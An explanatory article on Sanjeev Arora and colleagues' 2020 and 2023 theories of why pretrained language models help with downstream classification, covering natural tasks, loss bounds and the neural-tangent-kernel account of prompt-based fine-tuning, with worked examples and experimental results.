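# Sanjeev Arora on why pretrained language models help with downstream tasks

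## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next or to fill a gap. Engineers first train it on a very large body of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. Nobody has to label this text, because the correct words are already in it. The pretrained model then helps with other jobs, called downstream tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-authors have given two partial explanations of why learning to predict words helps with downstream tasks, the first in a 2020 paper and the second in a 2023 paper.

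GPT-2 is an example of the puzzle. OpenAI trained it "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Yet according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could do rudimentary reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarization without being trained for any of these tasks.

A second puzzle is why these models do well when engineers supply very few labels. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, took RoBERTa-large, a model from Facebook's AI laboratory, and trained it further on 32 labelled examples per task. It reached around 90% accuracy on new sentences in most of the two-way sentence classification tasks they tried. Models of this family have over 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The old rule of thumb is that a model with far more parameters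 than examples will overfit, meaning it memorizes those examples and does badly on new ones. A model with 100 million parameters has enough capacity to memorize any labelling of 32 examples, right or wrong. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) start from this difficulty in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and observe that existing theory does very little to explain it.

In *Opening the black box of deep learning*, the slides of a plenary lecture at the AAAI conference, Arora (2021) asked, "Why does training on Task A help later with solving Task B?" He compared this to a student who majors in mathematics and later does well in law school. The standard theory of learning assumes that the task stays the same, and it explains when a model that does well on its training sample will also do well on fresh examples from the same source. If the task changes, Arora writes, one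 must look for "learned skills" inside the trained model, and it is unclear how to define such a skill mathematically.

### The authors and the two papers

Arora came to Princeton in 1994. He became known for his work in computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. His awards include two Gödel Prizes (2001 and 2010) and the ACM Prize in Computing (2011), according to Princeton University's *Sanjeev Arora*. His later work is mostly on the mathematics of machine learning. The National Academy of Sciences' profile *Sanjeev Arora* lists the ability to "transfer learning from one dataset to a related dataset" among his aims, and describes most such questions as wide open mathematically. In January 2026, Tom Rocks Maths' *Creating a Superhuman AI Mathematician with Sanjeev Arora* introduced him as director of Princeton Language and Intelligence, the university's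 centre for research on language models.

Arora is the last author on both papers, and the first authors were younger Princeton researchers. Nikunj Saunshi is first author on the earlier one, *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020), which appeared as a preprint on 7 October 2020 and at the ICLR conference in 2021. Sadhika Malladi, its second author, also chose it as the subject of her general examination, and Princeton University's announcement, *Sadhika Malladi will present her General Exam* (2021), lists Arora as her adviser. Malladi is first author on the later paper, written with Alexander Wettig, Dingli Yu, Danqi Chen and Arora, which appeared as a preprint in October 2022 and at the ICML conference in 2023. Chen had also worked on RoBERTa and on the 32-example experiments above, and the 2023 paper draws on both.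 Both papers are about how learning works, and neither makes an argument about the risks of AI.

### How a language model handles a review

Take a short review that Gao and colleagues use as an example: "No reason to watch it." Add the two words "It was" and let a language model predict what follows. The text so far is the context, which the papers write as *s*. (Real models split words into smaller pieces, or tokens. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, speak of words for simplicity, and the same simplification does no harm here.)

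The model first turns the context into a list of *d* numbers, the features *f(s)*. In a model the size of RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, *d* is 768. Nearly all of the computation goes into this step. What remains is short. The model holds a matrix Φ of word embeddings, with one column of *d* numbers, φ_w, for each word *w* in the vocabulary. To score a word, it multiplies the features by that word's column, number by number, and adds up the products. A function known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

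p(w | s) = exp(φ_w · f(s)) / Σ_w′ exp(φ_w′ · f(s))

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 entries in RoBERTa. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the score of "terrible" exceeds the score of "great" by 2, "terrible" is e² (about 7.4) times as probable, whatever the other scores are. The context affects the prediction only through *f(s)*, so if two reviews produce the same features, the model gives every next word the same probability after both.

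Training requires a measure of how good the model's probabilities are, usually the cross-entropy loss. This is the average, over many positions in the text, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Arora's slides use the example "Rob went to the cafe and ordered a …", where the model gives "latte" a probability of 0.15, "danish" 0.1 and "dog" 0.00001. With natural logarithms, the loss at that position is about 1.9 if the next word is "latte", 2.3 if it is "danish" and 11.5 if it is "dog". The loss is therefore large when the model gives a tiny probability to a word that people do write. The model is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it.

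The loss can't fall to zero, because people don't always continue a text in the same way. After "No reason to watch it. It was" one writer puts "terrible", another "boring", a third "so". Arora and Goyal write the expected loss as the sum of the entropy of the language itself, which no model can remove, and an excess, which is the loss added by the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If writers are split evenly between two words, a perfect model has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and no excess. Arora and Goyal also take a well-known test sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and ask who feared violence. A human reader is certain that it was the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half again has a loss of log 2, but here all of it is excess, caused by failing to understand the sentence.

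The excess loss, written ε, is the amount by which a model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest achievable value. It is usually a small part of the total. Arora and Goyal cite a formula fitted to one family of models, in which this lowest value is 1.61 per token, and ten times the parameters and ten times the data cut the excess roughly in half. The total loss barely changes, though the model may have become much more capable. Text alone isn't enough to calculate ε, because the calculation also depends on how unpredictable human writing is, and Arora and Goyal point out that finding this out requires asking humans.

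### Next words and missing words

GPT-2 reads from left to right and predicts the next word. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) describes the training procedure, which comes from an earlier model, BERT. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. It replaces 80% of these with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to recover the original tokens, and the loss is again cross-entropy, computed only at the selected tokens.

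For the review, the input to a masked model would be "No reason to watch it. It was ___." The features are the vector that the model computes at the blank, and the embeddings and softmax work as before. The mathematics is similar enough that Malladi and colleagues state their theory for both kinds of model. Their experiments use only RoBERTa-base, a masked model with roughly 125 million parameters, because masked models are known to do better after fine-tuning. The 2020 paper is about next-word prediction.

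### Three ways to use a pretrained model

The most cautious way to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable with a pretrained language model keeps its parameters fixed and trains only a linear classifier on the features it produces for labelled reviews. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a cut-off. With 768 features, that means learning 769 numbers. A linear classifier can do very little, so if it works, the features must already have contained the sentiment in an easily readable form. The classifier can also take the model's word probabilities as input, and the 2020 paper bases its definition of a natural task on that version.

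Prompting needs no labelled examples. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, 2021) defines the method as using a template to turn the input into text with an unfilled slot, having the model fill the slot, and reading the answer off the result. Here the template adds "It was ___", and the user compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". By the softmax formula, "terrible" is more probable exactly when (φ_terrible − φ_great) · f(s) is positive. This expression is a weighted sum of the features, so a prompt with two answer words is a linear classifier with a cut-off at zero. Its weights are the difference between the two words' embeddings.

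Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on the labelled reviews and updates all the model's parameters. In the standard form, the engineer replaces the word-prediction step with a classifier that takes the features as input and starts with random weights. For a two-way task on RoBERTa-large, this adds 2,048 parameters, which is a lot to learn from 32 examples. In the prompt-based form, the engineer adds no parameters, but keeps the template and the embeddings of "great" and "terrible" and trains the model to fill the blank correctly.

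The choice makes a large difference. Gao and colleagues tried both forms on SST-2, a standard dataset of sentences from film reviews, with 16 examples of each class and five random draws of the examples. Standard fine-tuning averaged 81.4% accuracy and the prompt-based form 92.7%. They also varied the answer words. With "cat" for favourable and "dog" for unfavourable, accuracy was still 91.5%, so the model can learn an arbitrary code from 32 examples. With "terrible" for favourable and "great" for unfavourable, accuracy fell to 83.2% and varied far more between draws. Fine-tuning seems to work well with words unrelated to the task, and much less well with words whose ordinary meaning contradicts the label. These figures come from a pilot study on one dataset, but they fit the idea that fine-tuning works best when it has little to change. The 2023 paper expresses that idea mathematically,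 using a kernel (a fixed measure of similarity between inputs) to model the training process.

### Objective and inductive bias

Just after the café example, Arora's slides list three possible reasons why a linear classifier can find sentiment in a model's features: language modelling itself, the architecture of current networks, and the algorithms that train them. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora divide the explanation in a similar way. Part of it may lie in the training objective, meaning whatever follows from a low cross-entropy loss no matter which network achieved it. The rest would lie in the architecture and the training algorithm, which together favour some solutions over others with the same loss. This preference is usually called inductive bias.

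Another example in Arora's lecture shows that inductive bias can matter a great deal. A table of film ratings has a row for each user and a column for each film, and most entries are missing. The objective is to match the known entries. Infinitely many completed tables do so perfectly, and most of them are nonsense. One approach is to write the table as a product of two matrices and run gradient descent on these, with no penalty for complicated solutions. In experiments, this finds a completion about as good as the one from a classical method that statisticians designed for the purpose. A product of more than two matrices does better still. These good completions result from the training algorithm working on that particular product form, since the nonsensical tables score just as well on the objective.

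The 2020 paper analyzes only the training objective. Saunshi and colleagues ask what connects next-word prediction with classifying texts, and then how much that connection must help a model whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The approach is attractive because a theorem that depends only on the loss holds for any architecture. But such a theorem gives the same guarantee for two models with the same loss, and Arora and Goyal mention that models with equal cross-entropy are known to differ somewhat on language tasks.

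This kind of analysis does not cover fine-tuning, as Malladi and colleagues note of the 2020 paper. Two networks could assign identical probabilities to every word in every context and still change differently when trained on the same labelled review, because a step of gradient descent depends on how the parameters produce those probabilities. An explanation of fine-tuning therefore has to account for the architecture and the optimizer.

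## The 2020 account: classification as sentence completion

The next words in a text often indicate its class. Someone who has just praised a film is more likely to add ":)" than ":(", and if the review continues with "This movie is", the next word is more likely to be "good" than "bad". Saunshi and colleagues hypothesized that many of the classification tasks people care about can be recast as sentence completion. A model that predicts the next word well would then already contain the information needed to classify the text, and a linear classifier could extract it. To make this precise, they had to define which tasks qualify and work out how much small errors in the predictions can worsen classification.

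### Natural tasks

Imagine first a perfect predictor, which gives each word *w* its true probability p*(w | s) of coming after the context *s*. With a weight v_w for every word, a linear classifier on these probabilities has the score

v · p* = Σ_w v_w p*(w | s)

A positive score means "favourable" and a negative one "unfavourable". The hinge loss, a common way to penalize mistakes, is zero if the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall. For a score of 0.6, the loss is 0.4 if the review is favourable and 1.6 if it is unfavourable.

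Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than B in absolute value, brings the average loss on the task down to τ or less. (The 2023 paper uses "natural" in a different sense, which concerns infinitely wide networks.) Any prompt counts as part of the context, so classifying the same set of reviews can be a more or less natural task depending on the prompt that follows them.

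Some invented numbers illustrate the two constants. Suppose that after a review and the words "This movie is", the next word is "good" with probability 0.08 and "bad" with probability 0.02. The other 90% goes to words like "a" and "about", which don't indicate whether the review is positive or negative. Give "good" a weight of +10, "bad" a weight of −10 and every other word zero. The score is then 10 × 0.08 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.6. Among writers who use either "good" or "bad", 80% choose "good" and 20% choose "bad", so the score equals the difference between 0.8 and 0.2.

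The weight of 10 is 1 divided by 0.10, the combined probability of "good" and "bad". In general, B is about 1 divided by the combined probability of the indicative words. If that probability were only 1%, the weights would have to be around 100 to produce the same score.

The other constant, τ, is small when the task is unambiguous. Suppose the labels in the example are split in the same way as the words, so that 80% of such reviews are favourable. The average hinge loss at a score of 0.6 is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64. Weights of about 17 would raise the score to 1 and lower the loss to 0.4, which is the minimum because one review in five is unfavourable. If "good" had the whole 0.10 and every such review were favourable, weights of 10 would already give a score of 1 and no loss. A task doesn't have a single pair of constants, because allowing larger weights can make τ smaller.

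Many tasks are not natural. For example, whether a review contains an even number of letters is a clear yes-or-no question, but the answer doesn't affect what anyone writes next, so next-word probabilities don't help answer it.

### From a small excess loss to a good classifier

A real model's probabilities *p* differ from p*. Theorem 4.1 of the paper limits the damage. If the model's excess loss is at most ε and the task is (τ, B)-natural, then some linear classifier on the model's own word probabilities achieves

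loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

The new quantity, γ, measures how well the pretraining text covers the task's text. It is the largest number, up to 1, such that every context is at least γ times as probable in pretraining as in the task. If one pretraining context in a thousand comes from the same source as the task's texts, and the rest never overlap with them, γ is 0.001.

The proof takes the weights *v* that work on the true probabilities and applies them, unchanged, to the model's probabilities. The hinge loss is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by no more than the score does, so the extra loss is at most the average size of v · (p − p*) over the task's texts. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at most the square root of the average of (v · (p − p*))², so it is enough to bound the average square.

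That average is over the task's texts, whereas ε is an average over pretraining text. No context is more than 1/γ times as common in the task as in pretraining, so averaging over the task's texts instead of pretraining text increases the result by a factor of at most 1/γ.

The last step is to relate the squared error to the excess loss. Since no weight exceeds B, the size of v · (p − p*) is at most B times the sum, over all words, of the absolute differences between the two probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the square of this sum is at most twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. The average of this divergence over pretraining text equals the excess loss. The average squared error on the task is therefore at most 2B²ε/γ, and the square root of this limit is the second term of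 the bound.

The argument proves that good weights exist but does not show how many labelled examples are needed to find them, which matters when there is a weight for every word in the vocabulary.

### Putting numbers into the bound

If the indicative words have half the probability mass (so B = 2), ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the second term is √0.08, or about 0.28. The hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate, so the error rate on an unambiguous task would be at most about 28%. That is better than guessing, but far from the accuracy of actual models.

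With γ = 0.001 and everything else the same, the second term is about 8.9. This makes the bound vacuous, because a classifier that always answers zero, without reading the text, has a hinge loss of 1. The bound is also vacuous for the invented film review, even with perfect coverage (γ = 1), because with B = 10 and ε = 0.01 the second term is 1.4. Bringing it back to 0.28 would require an excess loss 25 times smaller. Under the formula that Arora and Goyal cite, that would take between four and five tenfold increases in both parameters and data.

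The bound still shows which quantities matter. Lower pretraining loss helps, as do pretraining text that resembles the task and a prompt that people tend to follow with an indicative word. However, if reviews in the pretraining text seldom continue with "This movie is", adding the phrase lowers B but may also lower γ. The bound can't predict the accuracy of a particular model. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper on how pretraining prepares a model for further training, reports a similar weakness in a different setting. It links cross-entropy over whole sequences to later performance, but the link can depend so heavily on sequence length that the resulting predictions are vacuous.

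One problem with γ is that it depends on the single worst-covered context. A text that is common in the task but almost absent from pretraining drives γ towards zero, even if the model predicts well there. Theorem 5.1 replaces γ with a coefficient that compares the size of the model's actual errors on the task's texts with their size on pretraining text. This coefficient is always at least γ, so the new bound is at least as tight. (The paper describes the new coefficient as "smaller", which must be a slip, since a smaller coefficient would weaken the guarantee.) Nobody can calculate the new coefficient exactly for a real model, because the errors are differences from the unknown true probabilities.

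### What a real model recovers

In Theorem 4.1, ε is the gap between a model's loss and a perfect predictor's, and a softmax model generally can't close that gap. It computes the scores of some 50,000 words from only *d* features (768 in the smallest GPT-2), so it can't produce most sets of 50,000 probabilities, however long it trains.

For a fixed matrix of word embeddings Φ, the slope of the loss with respect to the features *f(s)* is Φp − Φp*, where Φp is the average of the word embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities, and Φp* is the same average weighted by the true probabilities. The best features make this slope zero, so Φp = Φp*. The model then matches the true probabilities on *d* weighted sums, one for each row of Φ, but may be wrong about everything else. If "good" and "great" had identical embeddings, for instance, the model would have to give them equal probabilities,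 so it could get their combined probability right but the split between them wrong.

For sorting reviews, the split hardly matters, since both words indicate the same sentiment. Saunshi and colleagues use this to repair the theorem. They call Φp the conditional mean features and require the task to be natural with respect to Φ, meaning that the weights must have the form v_w = λ · φ_w for some list λ of *d* numbers, so that words with the same embedding get the same weight. A classifier on the true probabilities then needs only Φp*, because v · p* = λ · Φp*. Theorem 4.2 gives the same bound as before for a linear classifier on Φp. Here ε is the excess over the lowest loss that any features could reach with the given embeddings, which is a more attainable standard.

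An argument about slopes replaces Pinsker's inequality, which no longer applies because the reference point has changed. For a single context, v · (p − p*) is the slope *g* of the loss as the features move in the direction λ. The curvature in that direction is the variance of the weights under the model's word probabilities, which is at most B² because all the weights lie between −B and B. A curve with slope *g* and curvature of at most B² must fall by at least g²/(2B²) before it levels off. It can't fall by more than the excess loss, so g² is at most 2B² times that excess, the same bound as in the original proof.

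Engineers normally give their classifiers *f(s)*, however, and not Φp. Getting from one to the other takes an extra assumption, about the sum in the denominator of the softmax formula (the partition function). The slope of its logarithm with respect to *f(s)* is Φp. If the logarithm is a quadratic function of the features, its slope is linear, and so

Φp = A f(s) + b

for some fixed matrix A and vector b. Any linear classifier on Φp is then also a linear classifier on *f(s)*, and the guarantee carries over.

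The assumption is reasonable if the word embeddings look like random draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), which Arora wrote with other co-authors, used a related idea, that the partition function hardly varies from one context to the next. Saunshi and colleagues describe their quadratic version as a bit stronger. When they looked for the linear relation in GPT-2, the fit was weak, with residuals of 0.18 to 0.39 (an exact relation would leave none).

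### The tests on GPT-2

Saunshi and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. They kept the model fixed and trained linear classifiers on different features computed from it. They used the full SST dataset, so the accuracies below aren't comparable with the earlier ones from 32 examples.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy on SST, no prompt |
|---|---|
| Features f(s) | 87.5% |
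| Conditional mean features Φp | 83.3% |
| Probabilities of at most 30 chosen words | 82.6% |
| Random projection of all word probabilities | 67.5% |
| For comparison: fine-tuning the whole model | 91.4% |

The third row is the best evidence for the hypothesis. A classifier that uses a handful of the roughly 50,000 next-word probabilities does almost as well as one that uses the full conditional mean features, as one would expect if the review were an unfinished sentence and the verdict its likely ending. With the control, a random projection that mixes all the word probabilities in arbitrary proportions, the classifier loses much of its accuracy. Adding a prompt raised the accuracy of *f(s)* modestly, from 87.5% to 89.4%, which also fits the theory.

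The first two rows fit the theory less well. If the linear relation between Φp and *f(s)* were exact and reversible, linear classifiers on the two would be equally powerful, but *f(s)* is ahead by about four points. The theory doesn't explain why *f(s)*, which engineers actually use, does better than Φp, which the theorem covers. It also doesn't address the further gain from fine-tuning.

AG News is a dataset of news items sorted into four topics. A linear classifier on GPT-2's features reached 90.7% accuracy on it, but one that used only counts of words and short phrases (n-grams) reached 92.4%. Word counts are enough for such a task because, for example, news items about football contain football words. High accuracy on it is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything the task needs from next-word prediction.

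Saunshi and colleagues also checked whether the classification loss follows the square-root shape of the bound. If it followed the bound closely, halving the excess loss would cut the second term by about 29%. They fit a square-root curve to the losses they measured, but the curve had three free constants, so many other gently bending curves would probably have matched the points too. The agreement is therefore only mild support for that shape.

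### Two ways around the quadratic assumption

The analysis led to a different training objective, which the paper calls Quad. It replaces the logarithm of the partition function in cross-entropy with a quadratic expression, ½‖Φᵀf(s)‖². Setting the gradient of the new loss to zero gives ΦΦᵀf(s) = Φp*, so at the minimum *f(s)* is an exact linear function of the true conditional mean features, and the theorem applies to it without any assumption about the embeddings. Training also no longer requires summing over the vocabulary. The objective did well on some tasks and poorly on others. For models trained on Amazon reviews, Quad features gave 79.2% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for features from ordinary cross-entropy. The 2020 theory does not explain why cross-entropy did better here.

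Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, keeps the ordinary softmax and uses a different argument to derive a bound for *f(s)*. The task is to label single words, such as deciding whether the last word of "traveled to Jordan" is a location, and the classifier sees only the features the model computes from the surrounding context. Many other place names would fit in the same position, and their combined probability is evidence for the class "location". Wang assumes that words favouring the same class occur in similar contexts. Accurate prediction then brings their embeddings close together, which makes the logarithm of the combined evidence nearly linear in *f(s)*. Unlike Theorem 4.1, the resulting bound also includes a term that shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows.

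The theorem, however, requires the pretrained model to meet a very strict condition: its excess loss must be smaller than the frequency of the rarest word. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that frequency is at most 0.00002, far below the 0.01 in the examples above. Wang illustrates the theory with a simulated language of 48 words, whose rarest word can have a frequency of at most 1/48, or about 0.021. The more expressive of the two network designs levelled off at an excess of 0.074, still above that limit.

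## The 2023 account: fine-tuning as a small, nearly linear change

The 2020 theory covers classifiers that sit on top of an unchanged model. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and it beat every such classifier on SST. Malladi and colleagues asked when that change is small enough for a linear approximation to describe it.

### The neural tangent kernel

Write F(x) for the model's output on a review x. In a two-way task with a prompt, this can be the score of "great" minus the score of "terrible". (It is a single number, unlike the features *f(s)*.) The gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast this output changes as each parameter moves, so for RoBERTa-base it has about 125 million entries. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of two such gradients:

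K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

The kernel is large when the same adjustment to the parameters would push both outputs in the same direction. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 to study infinitely wide networks that start from random parameters. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that, with the usual scaling, the parameters of such a network barely move during training and the kernel stays fixed. Real networks often behave quite differently, but one can still compute the kernel at the pretrained parameters of a finite model, which gives the empirical NTK. Wei and colleagues did this for image recognition in 2022 and came within six percentage points of fine-tuning on several tasks. That result inspired the work of Malladi and colleagues.

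Training shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions. The first, linearization, is that each step changes the output by roughly the gradient times the change in the parameters. The second, fixed features, is that the gradient on any given input stays roughly as it was before fine-tuning. ("Features" here means the gradient.)

Together the conditions give a simple formula for one step of gradient descent. Let x_t be the training review at that step, and let χ be the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which the paper calls the output derivative. It acts as an error signal. If a review is favourable and the model gives "great" a probability of 0.5 against "terrible", then χ is −0.5. At a probability of 0.99, χ is only −0.01. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is χ∇F(x_t), so a step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηχ∇F(x_t). Linearization says that the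 output on another review x changes by the inner product of this movement with ∇F(x). Fixed features allows the pretrained gradients to stand in for the current ones, and the result is

change in F(x) ≈ −η χ K(x, x_t)

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and its gradient is (1, 0.5) on a favourable training review and (0.8, 0.6) on a similar test review. The kernel is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an output derivative of −0.5, training on the training review raises the output on the test review by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.055, which makes the model slightly more favourable towards it.

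Adding up many such steps gives the pretrained output plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training reviews. Instead of training the network, one can therefore compute the kernel once and fit one coefficient for each labelled example, which is a form of kernel regression. For 32 reviews, this means fitting 32 coefficients, while fine-tuning would adjust 125 million parameters.

That makes the absence of overfitting less mysterious but doesn't explain it. With such long gradients, 32 coefficients will usually be enough to fit any labelling of 32 examples, including a wrong one. Good performance on new examples depends on whether the kernel favours the right patterns. Malladi and colleagues leave this question to future work, but point to earlier results that use the kernel's spectrum (its eigenvalues) to bound the error on new examples.

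### A kernel for Adam

Engineers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that sets the step size for each parameter from running averages of its past gradients. Each update depends on the whole history of training, which makes a kernel hard to derive. But early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam roughly divides each entry of the gradient by its absolute value, leaving only the sign. Every parameter then moves up or down by the same amount η, as in SignGD.

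Theorem 4.3 of the paper gives the corresponding formula. If training with SignGD shows kernel behaviour, then

change in F(x) ≈ −η sign(χ) [∇F(x) · sign(∇F(x_t))]

In the two-parameter illustration, both entries of the training gradient are positive, so their signs are (1, 1). The expression in brackets is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the test output rises by 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14. Doubling the training gradient would double the effect of an ordinary step but would not change this result, because the signs would stay the same.

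The new kernel is not symmetric. Swapping the two reviews changes its value to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Standard kernel regression methods need a symmetric kernel, so the experiments also use a version that takes the signs of both gradients, though the theorem doesn't derive that version.

Replacing Adam with SignGD seems to hurt performance little in practice. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning with SignGD reached 87.6% on SST-2, against 88.3% for Adam. On TREC, a question-sorting task, SignGD reached 85.4%, against 79.6% for Adam. The theory still covers only early training, and Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

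### Why a prompt can keep the change small

Language models don't show kernel behaviour in pretraining, when their gradients change a great deal. Theorem 5.5 gives a possible reason why fine-tuning is different. With a good prompt, the error signal is tiny from the start.

The theorem concerns a series of increasingly wide models, all pretrained in the same way. A task, together with its prompt, is natural in the infinite-width limit if χ tends to zero on every labelled example as the width grows. For such a task, by the theorem, prompt-based fine-tuning meets both conditions of kernel behaviour in the limit. The result also requires that the outputs stay bounded as the width grows, that training can still change them, and that the network fits Tensor Programs, a framework for tracking how quantities in a network scale with its width. Transformers, including GPT-2 and RoBERTa, fit this framework.

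A toy example helps explain why a small error signal matters. Let the output be the product of two parameters, both equal to 1, and let the learning rate be 0.1. If the error signal χ is −0.5, one step raises each parameter to 1.05 and the output to 1.1025. The linear formula predicts a rise of 0.1, and the other 0.0025 comes from both parameters moving at once. If χ is −0.01, the linear part is 0.002 and the extra part is 0.000001. The linear part shrinks in proportion to χ but the extra part shrinks with its square, so the linear formula's error falls from 2.5% to 0.05% of the predicted change. The gradient also barely changes when χ is small. Malladi and colleagues illustrate their general proof with a similar calculation for a three-layer linear network. The general proof also has to show that the error signal stays small from one step to the next, which follows because each step changes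 the output by at most order χ.

For Adam, the theorem also assumes that the learning rate is smaller in fine-tuning than in pretraining, by a factor that matches the largest error signal. The assumption is needed because SignGD ignores the size of the error signal χ, so a small χ does not by itself produce a small step. Engineers do use smaller learning rates for fine-tuning, though they don't choose them by measuring χ.

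The definition of a natural task adapts the 2020 idea that a prompt turns classification into word prediction, which makes the downstream task a special case of pretraining. It is stricter than the earlier (τ, B) definition, which allowed some ambiguity. Suppose 80% of people would call a review favourable. A perfect predictor gives "great" a probability of 0.8, so the error signal is −0.2 even when the label is favourable, and increasing the model's width does not remove it.

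Standard fine-tuning adds a classifier with random weights, which breaks the assumption. The classifier's initial predictions are unrelated to the task, so the error signal is large however wide the pretrained model is. The model must then change substantially, so the argument for kernel behaviour fails.

The paper offers only weak evidence that the assumption holds for real models with real prompts. It compares the average size of the error signal, χ, in RoBERTa-base (width 768) and RoBERTa-large (width 1,024). The larger model is also deeper, because public models that differ only in width are hard to find. Across nine tasks, the error signal was smaller in the larger model on four, the same on two and larger on three. On SST-2 it was 0.32 for both models, compared with 0.5 for a model that gives the two answers equal probability. Because 0.32 is far from zero, the limit in the theorem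 can at best roughly explain why fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method on SST-2, if it does.

### The experiments on 14 tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks. Eight use single sentences, such as judging sentiment or sorting news by topic, and six use pairs of sentences, such as recognizing paraphrases. For each task they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They compared fine-tuning with regression on the empirical NTK. The table gives average accuracy for plain gradient descent with 16 examples per class.

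| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment), with prompt | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| SST-2, without prompt | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| MR (sentiment), with prompt | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| TREC (type of question), with prompt | 80.3% | 56.0% |
| MNLI (entailment), with prompt | 59.2% | 53.0% |

On SST-2, the prompt reduces the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel from 17.4 points to 0.7, as the theory predicts. The comparison is also fairly generous to the kernel, because in the runs without a prompt, the researchers first trained the new classifier with the rest of the model fixed instead of starting it from random weights. In a second experiment, they changed only the prompt's wording. When they removed "It was" and left a bare blank after the review, fine-tuning still reached 88.1% on SST-2, but the kernel fell to 78.3%.

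The researchers tested linearization and fixed features directly, because a kernel method can be as accurate as fine-tuning without following the same path. For linearization, they put the parameters reached by fine-tuning into the linear approximation around the pretrained model. On SST-2, the pretrained model with its prompt scored 79.0% before fine-tuning, the approximation scored 87.5%, and the model fine-tuned with Adam scored 88.3%. The linear part of the change accounts for about nine tenths of the gain. For fixed features, they computed the kernel before and after fine-tuning and measured the average relative difference between the entries.

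They counted a task as solved if the kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance. Linearization held if the approximation recovered at least half of the gain from fine-tuning, and fixed features held if the kernel distance was below 2. The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of them showed kernel behaviour.

The researchers chose these thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. Both thresholds are loose. On RTE, an entailment task, fine-tuning with Adam on 16 examples per class reached only 57.6%, and the model had already scored 53.1%, or 92% of that, before fine-tuning. The distance threshold is even looser, because a relative distance of 2 would mean that entries of the kernel change by twice their own size on average. The distance on SST-2 was only 0.39, but some tasks where the kernel does badly also pass this test.

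The word "consistently" also covers a wide range of results, with strong evidence for kernel behaviour on sentiment tasks and uneven evidence elsewhere. SST-2 and CR, a set of customer reviews, met all the criteria in every sample, with both optimizers and both sizes of training set. MRPC, a paraphrase task that the paper doesn't list among the failures, met them in two of five samples when the model was trained by plain gradient descent on 64 examples per class.

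### Where the kernel falls short

On TREC, the kernel's gap to fine-tuning shrinks as the data grow, from 24.3 points with 16 examples per class to 15.4 with 64 and 9.0 with 512. On MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the gap widens from 6.2 to 8.3 to 11.0 points. Extra MNLI examples help fine-tuning more than they help the fixed-gradient kernel, which suggests that fine-tuning also learns useful changes to the features.

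Malladi and colleagues blame prompts that don't suit the tasks. In TREC, the prompt is only a blank and a colon before the question, which barely indicates that the model should name the type of answer. In MNLI, the blank stands between the two sentences and can be filled with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", but "Maybe" often makes the result ungrammatical. MPQA, which involves classifying opinions as positive or negative, uses the same "It was ___" prompt as the film reviews, though many of its texts are only one or two words long.

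The paper's figures for TREC support this explanation. With 512 examples per class, the kernel reached 93.3% without the prompt and 88.2% with it, so the prompt seems to hurt accuracy. The evidence from MNLI is less clear. With 16 examples per class, removing the prompt lowered the kernel's accuracy from 53.0% to 34.9%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so the prompt was evidently useful, even if awkward. The paper also compares alternative prompts on six tasks, but not on TREC, MNLI or MPQA, so these experiments don't show whether better wording would have closed the gaps.

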